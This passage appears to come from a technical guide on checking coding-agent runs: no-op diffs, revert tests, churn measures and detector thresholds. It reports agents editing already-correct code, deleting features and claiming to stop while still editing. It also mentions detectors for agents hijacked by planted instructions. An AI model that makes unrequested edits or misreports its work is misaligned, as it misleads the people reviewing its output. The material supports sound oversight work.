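In Python, `-w` can hide a real fix, because indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or an `if` block. If the correct fix is to indent a line so that it runs only for valid dates, `git diff -w` prints nothing and the check flags a good run. The milder option `-b` ignores changes in the amount of existing whitespace, so it also hides the fix when the indentation grows from four spaces to eight. For Python, `--ignore-space-at-eol` is safer because it ignores whitespace only at the ends of lines. In any language, spaces inside quoted text can matter.

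The `-I` option takes a pattern and ignores a change if every line in it matches. Kępień added this option to Git in the commit *diff* and gives comment-only changes as an example of its use. The pattern in the table matches lines whose first character after any spaces is `#`, which starts a comment in Python.

For the date parser, this command still prints all eight changed lines. The comment is directly above the variable, so Git treats the two edits as one change. Git hides a change only if all its lines match the pattern, and the variable lines don't. The manual for GNU diff, a separate tool, describes the same rule. The rule can leave a comment edit visible, but it won't hide a code edit beside it.

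The pattern that matches comments has to suit the language, since lines that begin with `#` in C are instructions to the compiler, not comments. Some comments also have an effect, such as the first line of a script, which can name the program that runs it. To detect a diff that changes only documentation, a script can list the changed files with `git diff --name-only START END` and test whether all of them are documentation. A text file that the program reads, such as an email template, should not count as documentation.

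### Comparing syntax trees

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which functions contain statements and statements contain names, numbers and operations. The tree leaves out spacing and line breaks that have no meaning. Difftastic, an open-source tool for more than 30 programming languages, can check whether two files have the same tree:

`difft --check-only --exit-code --ignore-comments before.py after.py`

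The command returns 0 for a match and 1 for a difference. Difftastic recognises when whitespace matters, so it doesn't ignore meaningful indentation changes in Python as `-w` does. If it can't parse a file, it compares the lines, so that it never treats two syntactically different files as the same. According to its manual page, Difftastic counts any changed byte as a difference when it can't identify a file's language.

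In the date parser diff, the reworded comment no longer counts as a change. The renamed variable and swapped imports still do, because names are part of the syntax tree and Difftastic always treats order as significant.

*Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories* (Kawrykow and Robillard, 2011) presents DiffCat, a tool for Java that can also discount renaming. DiffCat first looks for renamed classes, methods, fields and variables, then puts the old names back and compares the syntax trees again. If a difference disappears, it came only from the renaming. DiffCat also recognises other cosmetic edits, such as adding the keyword `this` where it has no effect. It doesn't need a complete, compilable program, which is useful because old versions are often hard to rebuild.

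Kawrykow and Robillard applied DiffCat to more than 24,000 sets of changes from seven open-source systems, leaving out whitespace and comments. Of 80,378 updates to methods (functions that belong to a class), 7,211 (9.0%) consisted entirely of these non-essential differences. The share ranged from 2.6% to 15.5% across the systems. On manual inspection, DiffCat was correct for 98.8% of the updates it had classed as non-essential.

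The share was 2.6% in changes that updated one to three methods and 14.2% in those that updated 20 or more. One change to the file-sharing program Azureus affected 77 methods and over 700 lines, but the developer had only renamed a class to `ConstantsV3`. A length check would probably flag a change like that, and restoring the old name would show that the rename accounts for most of the diff.

These percentages apply to methods, not whole diffs. Developers mixed non-essential updates with essential ones in 79% of cases, so diffs that do nothing at all must be rarer.

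### Comparing compiled code

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, dropping comments and, in many languages, local variable names. If two versions compile to the same instructions, they do the same thing when run in the same way. The match applies only to the compiler and settings used, and it doesn't cover code that those settings leave out, such as a section for a different operating system.

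The Linux kernel's scripts include objdiff, which compares the compiled code of two commits. Its developer wrote it while cleaning up two encryption drivers, to confirm that commits changing more than 90% of the lines had not accidentally changed the compiled code.

Equivalent builds can still differ because of line numbers. Compilers can add debug data that links each instruction to a line of source code. If an agent adds one comment line at the top of a file, the line numbers below it shift and the debug data changes. Boyd's *scripts*, a later change to objdiff, made the tool strip debug data before comparing and discard a kernel table that caused similar false differences.

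Line numbers can also enter the program itself. In C, `__LINE__` gives the current line number, and developers often put it in error messages, so moving that code to a different line can change the compiled program. The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/tools/objtool/klp-diff.c* describes a tool that inserts directives to keep the original line numbers when the changed code is compiled.

Build timestamps and folder names can also cause false differences. A simple test is to build the starting files twice. If the two builds differ, the comparison is unreliable until someone removes the cause.

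A less strict comparison can ignore some of these differences. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) collected 14,156 pairs of compiled Java programs that different providers had built from the same source code. Their paper, *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, proposes several levels of equivalence to replace the requirement of identical bytes. *DALEQ* (2025) builds on these levels and discusses the risk that a looser comparison will treat two programs as equivalent when they are not.

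Python compiles to bytecode, the instructions for its interpreter. Bytecode refers to a local variable by its position, so renaming `d` to `day` doesn't change the instructions. Python also stores variable names and line numbers with the instructions, which the comparison has to leave out. The swapped imports still produce a difference because the bytecode loads the two files in the order given. The date parser diff therefore doesn't match in any of the five comparisons.

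### Why a difference doesn't prove an effect

The swapped imports may change what the parser does, because Python runs the code in a file when a program first imports it. Suppose `uk_dates` and `us_dates` each set the default date format when they load. Before the diff, `us_dates` loads last, so the parser reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March. After the diff, `uk_dates` loads last, and the parser reads the same text as 3 April. If both files only define functions, the swap has no effect on the parser, but the bytecode still differs.

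More analysis could settle this case, but no tool can settle them all. For any program P, we can write a file that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 0. If P eventually finishes, changing the 0 to 1 changes what the file prints. If P runs forever, the edit has no effect because neither version prints anything.

A tool that could decide equivalence for all pairs of programs could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A match can prove that a diff does nothing, within the limits described above, but some diffs that do nothing may never produce a match.

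### How many equivalent edits a compiler finds

In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015) measured how often comparing compiled code finds equivalent programs. They studied mutation testing, in which a tool makes small edits to a program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, to see whether the program's tests detect them. Some edits don't change what the program does, so no test can detect them. Papadakis and colleagues compiled each edited program with the C compiler gcc and compared the result with the compiled original.

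A test of the method used 18 programs with 990 edits that people had already identified as equivalent to the original code. The method found about 30% of these edits. At one common compiler setting, the share it found ranged from 9% to 100% across programs.

Most of the matches depended on optimisation, in which the compiler simplifies a program to make it faster. For example, if a program never uses the result of a calculation, an optimising compiler may delete the calculation, along with any edit to it. The method found 10% of the equivalent edits without optimisation and 29% with the lowest optimisation setting.

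On parts of six larger programs, including Git and the text editor Vim, the method identified 9,551 of 129,161 edited versions (7.4%) as equivalent to the original. Compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per version. Papadakis and colleagues suggested that development tools could run this comparison after each edit as a sanity check. Each version they tested contained a single artificial edit, while an agent's diff usually contains many edits, so neither percentage is a good estimate for agents.

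People also make mistakes when judging whether a change affects a program's behavior. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which testers judged 25 equivalent and 25 non-equivalent versions and were right about 80% of the time. Reverting a change and rerunning the program can provide further evidence.

### Empty diffs caused by the editing tool

An agent may return an empty diff because its edits failed to apply. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) changed the tools that agents used on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The original tools often required an agent to quote the exact text it wanted to replace, so a difference in spacing could make an edit fail. With the new tools, the agent could name the function or class it wanted to read or change, and the software located it.

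The table shows how many runs ended in an empty patch (diff). Every task in this benchmark requires a code change, so an empty patch is always a failure. The totals of failed runs are calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Empty patches among failed runs, original tools | Empty patches among failed runs, new tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 233 of 402 (58%) | 36 of 298 (12%) |
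| GPT-5-mini | 35 of 198 (18%) | 6 of 190 (3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 179 of 434 (41%) | 138 of 435 (32%) |

The models and their instructions stayed the same, so the tools, rather than agents avoiding work, caused most of the empty patches from the two GPT-5 models. Kim and colleagues report that runs with empty patches typically ended after repeated invalid edits, code that the software couldn't parse, or cycles of tool calls. The reading tool changed along with the editing tool, so easier editing may not be the only reason that empty patches became less common.

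For Qwen3-8B, the number of empty patches fell by 41 but the success rate didn't improve. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning was the limiting factor. GPT-5-nano solved about twice as many tasks with the new tools, but it also produced more non-empty patches that failed, 262 compared with 169. Checking for an empty diff therefore caught 58% of its failures with the original tools and only 12% with the new ones.

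The log helps explain an empty diff. A series of rejected edits suggests a problem with the editing tool, while a log with no attempted edits suggests that the agent gave up early or found nothing to change.

### When a diff should change nothing

For some tasks, a no-op diff or an empty one is the correct result:

| Task | Correct result | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Format the code | same syntax tree | the tree has changed |
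| Update comments or documentation | only comments or documentation differ | code has changed |
| Refactor without changing behaviour | same behaviour | a test gives a new result |
| Fix a bug that someone has already fixed | empty diff | working code has changed |

The check should take the expected result from the task text, not from the agent's report. Otherwise, an agent that failed to fix the date parser could avoid the flag by describing its eight-line diff as a refactoring.

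For formatting tasks, the check instead flags a diff that changes the program. Refactoring is harder to check this way, because reorganised code often compiles to different instructions even when its behaviour is the same. A difference in compiled code therefore would not show that a refactoring had failed, though a match would confirm that it had succeeded.

If the agent says that someone has already fixed the bug, a reviewer can confirm it by testing the starting files.

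## Testing whether a change matters by reverting it and watching later edits

If the compiled code differs after a run, the agent changed something, but the change may be unrelated to the task. The revert test looks for such changes by undoing part of the diff and rerunning the task's tests. Copies of the files saved during the run can also reveal work that the agent later undid.

### The revert test step by step

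The test applies only to a run whose final files pass the task's tests. It has four steps:

1. Split the diff into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines, and a new or deleted file counts as one block.
2. Undo one block and leave the others in place.
3. Rerun the tests. If a test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
4. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

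The score for the whole diff is

share of needed blocks = (blocks whose removal makes a test fail) / (all blocks)

Suppose the agent's fix to the date parser has three blocks. Block A adds a table with the number of days in each month. Block B uses the table to check the day before the parser builds the date, and block C repeats the check afterwards. Removing A crashes the program because B and C refer to the table, so A is needed. If only B or only C is removed, the other still rejects 30 February and the tests pass, so both count as unneeded. The share of needed blocks is therefore 1/3.

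Removing B and C together would bring the bug back, so the smallest working version has two blocks. Someone shortening a patch can avoid this mistake by keeping each successful removal before trying the next. Once B is gone, removing C makes a test fail, so C has to stay in the patch.

The problem seems rare. Goel and colleagues removed all the unneeded blocks from each patch at once, using a stricter definition of "unneeded" described below. This broke 14 of the 2,943 patches that had more than one block of code.

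### Over-editing in 7,660 successful runs

Goel and colleagues applied the revert test to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models: 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. They graded the human developers' patches the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 86% as many lines of code as the developer, although the agents' long patches, described earlier, suggest heavy over-editing. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers on the same tasks. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

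The models differed more than these averages suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 left less unneeded code than developers did, while three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

An average of 0.887 means that 11% of the code blocks in a typical agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. These averages weight every patch equally, including patches with a single code block, which automatically score 1 and made up half of the developers' patches. Pooling all blocks, which gives large patches more weight, raises the unneeded share to about 26% for agents and 33% for developers.

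Undoing an agent's test edits almost never changes its SWE-bench result, because SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading. Added tests therefore need a separate check. To find out whether they were useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, and the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

### When the tests pass but the program has changed

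The tests probably don't cover everything that developers' accepted fixes do, since it would be surprising if a third of the code in those fixes did nothing useful. If one block makes the date parser reject 31 April and the tests try only 30 February, the tests will pass with or without that block, but removing it will change the result for a user who types 31 April.

Goel and colleagues checked for such differences by giving a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the bug report and the lines in question. The model wrote short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. The researchers ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. Of the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks they probed, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour. The scripts also detected a change for all 112 needed agent blocks used as a control.

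| Result of the scripts | Share of probed blocks |
|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developer's version matches neither | 8.5% |
| The block makes no difference | 11.5% |

The first row is mostly useful work that the tests missed. The second row is closer to over-editing, because the agent changed behaviour that the developer left alone. Only the last row resembles a no-op diff, though other inputs might still reveal a difference.

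A stronger version of the revert test also counts a block as needed if the developer's version behaves like the full patch. According to the paper, this reduced the share of developers' blocks marked as unneeded from 33% to 3%. The published counts suggest about 5%, since 363 of the 434 developer blocks marked as unneeded by the tests alone changed behaviour.

However, the stronger test favours developers. A developer's patch always behaves like itself, so any developer block with a detectable effect counts as needed, while an agent's block must also match what the developer did. A third definition removes this advantage by counting any detected change in behaviour:

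| A block is needed if removing it | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or undoes behaviour that the developer's version shares | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any detected way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The ranking of agents and developers reverses twice as the definition of a needed block changes, so a share of needed blocks means little unless the definition is given. The third definition is also poor at detecting drift, because an unrequested feature changes behaviour and would count as needed.

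The plain revert test finds work outside the task better than block size does, but it still makes many errors. Goel and colleagues looked for agent code outside every function that the developer had changed. Whether the revert test showed a block to be unneeded predicted this with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.478 for block size. The revert test had a precision of 43% and a recall of 62%. A valid fix can also change different functions from the developer's, so even a perfect score would not measure drift exactly.

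### Pruning patches

The revert test can also shorten a patch automatically. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses the log to decide what to remove first. It groups the edits an agent made between two test runs and tries removing each group, starting with the latest. It then tries removing all remaining edits to one file at a time, and finally single edits. It keeps a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. It repeats each stage until nothing more can be removed, so no remaining edit is removable on its own.

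In one example, an agent fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel changed 21 lines over three attempts. TRIM removed all but three of those lines, and the three matched the human fix. Across four agents working on kernel crashes, it removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the changed lines. Removing edits in groups also saved time, which matters when one kernel test takes about 30 minutes. On one agent's patches, TRIM needed about 2,600 test runs, while a standard method that doesn't use the log needed 5,200 to remove a similar amount.

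On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM removed 20.0% of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests. This 99.1% pass rate slightly overstates how safely TRIM removes lines, because it left 237 of the patches unchanged. Of the 93 patches it shortened, 3 failed the tests.

Goel and colleagues found pruning riskier. They removed code blocks from patches as long as the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed, then ran the task's hidden tests. Of 2,495 patches, 89.1% still passed. But 1,468 of the 2,495 had only one code block, which the method never removes, and about a quarter of the rest failed. Most of the wrongly removed blocks did something that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests covered.

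They also asked models to justify each block of a finished patch and drop the rest:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches still passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the available tests | 46% | 67% | 89.1% |
| Asking a model to justify each block | 66% | 36% | 98.2% |

Neither method is reliable enough to replace a patch without review, but a list of removable blocks could help a reviewer decide where to look. Mathai and colleagues also had agents shorten patches without a fixed procedure. The agents removed less than TRIM did, and between 3.8% and 44.9% of their attempts were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew. *Refine After Generation* (2026) instead trains a small model to shorten finished patches. The methods compared with this model lost 49 to 217 solved tasks while shrinking the patches.

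The two main studies disagree about where unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to leftovers from failed attempts. Goel and colleagues traced each block to the step that last changed it and found that 83% of the unneeded code came from steps where the agent was writing its fix. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks came from exploring or debugging.

Part of the disagreement may come from labeling, since a failed first fix counts as a fix in one study and a leftover in the other. The studies also used different models. Mathai and colleagues used the older Claude Sonnet 4 for their SWE-bench runs, and about half of the lines that TRIM removed there were in scripts the agent had written to reproduce the bug. Such scripts almost never remained in the final patch among the newer models that Goel and colleagues studied.

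### Edits to code that was already correct

Undoing the whole diff is a useful check before testing single blocks. If the task's tests also pass on the starting files, they can't show that any part of the diff was needed. Either the tests don't cover the task, or there was nothing to fix.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, created 200 tasks that needed no code change by taking bugs from SWE-bench Verified and applying the developer's fix before the agent started. The agent could add tests or comments, but any change to the code counted as a mistake. The five models changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

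A language model then labelled the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the runs in which Claude edited the code, 87.1% included a fix for something other than the reported bug, and 47.1% included an edit that did not change the program's behaviour. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the labelling model found such edits more often than human annotators did.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports similar behaviour from four models. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the code in 64% of its runs, and Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 changed it in every run. Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs. When an outside checker first reported that there was nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs.

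Instructions also help, but they can make agents leave real bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and to make no changes if it was gone. The share of runs in which the model correctly left the code alone rose from 65.0% to 80.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. But when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, the same instruction also raised the share of runs with no code change, from 70.7% to 81.3% for Sonnet and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

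### Work that cancels itself out

Some unneeded work does not appear in the final diff. Goel and colleagues found 3,035 successful runs in which the agent kept editing after its own tests had first all passed. They rebuilt each patch as it stood at that moment, and 2,939 of those they compared already passed the task's tests. In 1,259 of these 2,939 runs (43%), the later edits cancelled each other out. In most of the others, the agent changed only tests, documentation or settings.

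Undoing work can be useful, however. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how far agents moved towards a known correct patch and back again:

distance = 1 − (lines of the correct patch already in place) / (all lines of the correct patch)

backtracking = current distance − smallest distance so far

If several correct patches are known, the distance is to the closest one. Suppose the correct fix to the date parser changes six lines. An agent that has made four of those changes is at a distance of 0.33. If it then undoes three of them, the distance rises to 0.83 and backtracking is 0.50.

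Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but average backtracking peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. In one of Gemini's runs, the agent deliberately reverted an edit, found a second bug as a result, and solved the task. A check that treated every reversal as a fault would have flagged that run. The backtracking measure also needs a correct patch for comparison, so it works on benchmarks but not on new tasks.

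### Measures of churn, rollback and re-creation

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, use measures that need only a saved copy of the program after each turn, meaning each request and the agent's response to it:

churn = (lines added, deleted or edited, summed over the turns) / (lines in the starting program)

rollback = number of deletions of classes or methods that the agent itself had added

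re-creation = number of classes or methods that are present, then absent, then present again

Suppose the date parser has 100 lines and the user makes four requests:

| Turn | Lines changed | Function `days_in_month` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | added |
| 2 | 30 | removed |
| 3 | 0 | absent |
| 4 | 50 | added again |

Churn is (40 + 30)/100 = 0.7 before the agent first stops editing and 50/100 = 0.5 afterwards. Rollback and re-creation are both 1. A diff between the starting and final files would show only one new function.

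Another of their measures is the share of changed classes and methods that the agent had already changed in an earlier turn. A high share suggests that the agent keeps reworking the same code, but an agent improving a difficult function step by step would also score high.

### Ten requests to refactor clean code

Jiang and colleagues tested these measures on 50 short Java implementations of textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked the agent ten times to refactor each program, which means improving its structure without changing what it does, but never said what to change or why. Across five models and 60 programs, only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

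Most of the improvement came in the first turn, when complexity and the number of common design faults fell sharply. Later turns improved the code little, while classes became more dependent on one another. The researchers didn't check whether the programs still worked.

On the algorithm programs, churn before the first stop ranged from 8.22 times the original code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30.97 times for GPT-5.4. On the student projects, which started much larger, it was less than 1 times the original code. These figures also depend on how long a model kept going, since all ten turns count for a run that never stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs, after about three turns on average, but then resumed and changed another 6.69 times the original code.

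On the same programs, the average number of deleted additions (rollback) ranged from 1.5 for GPT-5.5 to 13.0 for GPT-5.4. Re-creation was rarer, at 0.02 per program for both Claude models and 1.32 for GPT-5.4 mini.

Agents also edited code in turns where they said that no more changes were needed. The paper reports these rates for the algorithm programs:

| Model | Stop claims accompanied by edits |
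|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.0% |

On the student projects, the rate for Opus was 71.7%, more than twice that of any other model.

These rates are uncertain because a keyword search identified the stop claims. An agent that writes "the code is already well structured, so I only renamed one variable" could match a keyword without contradicting itself. The search had a precision of 72%, but the researchers calculated this by treating every match in a turn with edits as a false alarm, and the table counts those same turns as contradictions. Separating real contradictions from bad matches would require reading the messages.

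The study measures compliance with a pointless request rather than drift, because the user kept asking for refactoring and the agent stayed on that task even when the edits had no value. Jiang and colleagues describe their user as a worst case. In smaller follow-up tests, agents also kept editing when the requests were more specific and when the programs were large open-source projects.

Rollback and re-creation are more useful for detecting drift in a run with one fixed instruction, because repeated requests can't explain the reversals. Even there, the check needs a baseline from trusted runs of how much reversal is normal, since an agent may add a function, learn from a failed test that it was a bad idea, and rightly remove it.

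### Edits after the code is merged

After the run, a project's history can also give evidence of whether a change mattered. If developers soon rewrite the code an agent added, perhaps it was never needed. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how reliable this evidence is by comparing how long agents' and humans' lines lasted before someone changed them. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects.

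In a comparison of code across projects, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed that lines written by the agent Devin changed sooner than human ones if every line counted as independent evidence. But one commit can change hundreds of lines in the same project, so the lines aren't independent. When the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions showed a difference, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

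It is also hard to determine automatically why code was later edited. When commits were labeled by the reason for the change, labels from keyword rules matched people's labels poorly (kappa 0.38), while labels from language models matched about as well as a second person's (0.69 to 0.72). Even when the reason is identified correctly, the edit may reflect a new requirement rather than a fault in the original work. If the date parser has to accept dates in French, developers may rewrite a fix that was correct when the agent made it.

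## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Trusted runs show how often good runs get extreme scores, which is enough to set a threshold but not to estimate how many bad runs the check will catch or what share of its flags will be right.

### Taking a quantile of the trusted scores

A team first decides what share of good runs it is willing to flag. It then finds the score that only this share of its trusted runs exceeds, which is a quantile of the trusted scores. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, give an exact rule, which they use in a monitor that warns of failure while an agent is still working:

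k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of trusted runs and α is the tolerated false positive rate. The check flags a run that scores above the k-th smallest trusted score. With 200 trusted runs and a rate of 5%, k is 191, so nine trusted runs lie above the threshold. For similarity to the task, where low values are the unusual ones, the sign of the score has to be reversed first.

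The same rule can be written as a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it by rank:

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

Suppose 6 of the 200 trusted runs took 90 steps or more. The 90-step run on the date parser then has p = 7/201 = 0.035, so a 5% threshold flags it and a 1% threshold does not. The formula does not assume that step counts follow a normal distribution. If the new run is a good one of the same kind as the trusted runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so the chance that it is among the seven longest is 7/201.

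With n trusted runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The larger customer service set has 64 trusted runs, so its smallest p-value is 1/65, or 1.5%, and a 1% threshold would never flag anything. With 99 trusted runs, the smallest p-value is exactly 1%, so a 1% threshold can flag only a run more extreme than all 99, and a single outlier among the trusted runs would set the cutoff.

To test for both unusually long and unusually short runs, a length check can compute a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one. The 90-step run then has p = 0.07, and a 1% threshold requires at least 199 trusted runs.

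### How far the real rate can be from the target

Bates and colleagues note that the chosen false positive rate holds only on average over all the trusted sets a team might have collected, so the real rate with the team's one set may be higher or lower. For continuous scores, the real rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of trusted runs, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1) × α rounded down. With 200 trusted runs and a 5% target, the rate averages 5.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 99 trusted runs and a 1% target, the chance that the real rate is above 2% is 0.98 to the power 99, or 14%.

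A team can ask for more certainty at the price of a stricter threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, choose the threshold so that the real rate stays at or below α with probability 1 − δ. This requires

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

because with fewer runs there is too large a chance that no trusted run at all falls in the most extreme share α. To be 95% sure of a 5% rate takes at least 59 trusted runs, and to be 95% sure of a 1% rate takes 299. With 200 trusted runs and a 5% rate, the threshold moves from the tenth most extreme trusted score to the fifth.

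Measured false alarm rates also differ from their targets. With a target of 10%, PrefixGuard's average rates were 7.2% to 9.1% on WebArena, a set of browser tasks, and 10.8% to 13.1% on τ²-bench. All 18 versions of the monitor exceeded the target on τ²-bench, but they shared the same trusted runs and test runs, so one unlucky split may explain all 18 results. A small test can also produce only certain rates. *CatchBench* (2026) had 82 pairs of runs, so each false alarm added 1.2 percentage points, and a 5% target became 6.1%. Its tables list each check's actual rate.

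### When new good runs differ from the trusted ones

The rank argument assumes that new good runs are exchangeable with the trusted ones. This means that if you mixed a new good run in with the trusted runs, its score wouldn't help you identify it.

Suppose the 200 trusted runs are small bug fixes and the team starts assigning changes that span 40 files. Good runs may now take 150 steps, and the check will flag most of them even though its nominal false alarm rate is still 5%. Switching to a model that takes fewer steps makes false alarms rare instead, so the change is harder to notice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets thresholds for two-armed robots in the same way, notes that its guarantee does not strictly hold once hardware wears or operators behave differently.

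The p-values give a rough test of the assumption that good runs resemble the trusted ones. If it holds, about a tenth of good runs should have a p-value below 0.1. If 30% of this week's runs are below 0.1, either many runs are bad or the baseline is out of date.

Bad runs hidden among the trusted ones also shift the rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually make a check too cautious about raising alarms. If five of the 200 trusted runs are really endless loops, a new run that repeats itself more than every good run but less than those five has p = 6/201 = 0.03, so a 1% threshold misses it. The effect reverses if the hidden bad runs score lower than good ones. For instance, runs that gave up early would lower the upper limit on length and cause more false alarms.

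### From the false positive rate to precision

Even a threshold that meets its target exactly can produce mostly false alarms. Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* applies this formula to its customer service agents. At a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. The first figure is enough to recover the recall r:

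0.25 = 0.05r / (0.05r + 0.10 × 0.95), so r = 0.02375 / 0.0375 = 0.63

The appendix gives 0.632, and a recall of 0.576 when the false positive rate is 5%. For 1,000 runs, these rates imply:

| Failed runs | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 32 | 18 | 95 | 25% |
| 50 | 5% | 29 | 21 | 48 | 38% |
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 4 | 50 | 10% |

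With 50 failed runs, the stricter threshold halves the false alarms and misses only about three more failures. Naagarajan and Streif advise choosing the threshold based on how many flags people have time to read. When bad runs are rare, the number of flags is easy to predict, because the share of all runs flagged is only slightly above the false positive rate.

The detector's precision in the experiment was 0.978 because 144 of the 165 runs had failed. If one run in a hundred failed, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

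These figures are for a detector that adds three signals: the model's internal activations, tool errors, and the distance of the agent's text from trusted text. Teams that use a model through a company's interface usually can't read its activations. Text distance alone did almost as well on the same 165 runs, but on the larger set of 660, transcript-only checks ranked runs less well than activations did. In ordinary use, the precision of transcript-only checks would probably be lower than the table suggests.

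The small set had 21 trusted runs, and the published precision and recall imply that the threshold flagged two of them. The rank formula implies that such a threshold would flag 3/22, or about 14%, of new good runs on average. Precision at a 5% failure rate would then be about 20%, not 25%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found the same pattern for agents hijacked by planted instructions. In the eleven evaluations of log-reading detectors it reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was only 0.076 when 2% of runs were attacked, or about 12 false alarms for each real one.

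With the attack rate still at 2%, Abbasi and colleagues also varied the share of good runs designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A false positive rate measured on easy tasks will underestimate the rate for a team whose agents mostly do hard ones.

### How much a flag changes the odds

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a flag without the base rate:

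likelihood ratio = recall / false positive rate = 0.632 / 0.10 = 6.3

A flag multiplies the odds that a run is bad by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, which is 6.3 here. When 5% of runs are bad, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 6.3 to 19, a probability of 25%. When 1% are bad, they go from 1 to 99 to 6.3 to 99, a probability of 6%. For half of the flags to be right when 5% of runs are bad, the ratio would have to be 19, which requires a false positive rate of 3.3% at the same recall.

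The absence of a flag is weaker evidence than a flag. It multiplies the odds of failure by (1 − 0.632)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.41, which lowers the chance that a run failed only from 5% to about 2%.

A check that can't detect a fault still flags some bad runs, but it flags good runs at the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is 1. *CatchBench* includes such a check as a control. The check counts the links between steps, and the planted fault redirects a link without changing the count. It flagged 6.1% of the bad runs, the same as its false positive rate.

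### Several checks on the same run

A team that runs four checks and looks at any run with at least one flag will see more false alarms than each threshold suggests. If the checks are independent and each flags 5% of good runs, the share of good runs with at least one flag is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated false alarm rate by the number of checks. With a tolerated rate of 5% and four checks, each check can flag 1.25% of good runs. Together, the four checks flag 4.9% of good runs if they are independent, and the total can't exceed 5% if they overlap. But a 1.25% threshold needs at least 79 trusted runs, and the stricter thresholds catch fewer bad runs.

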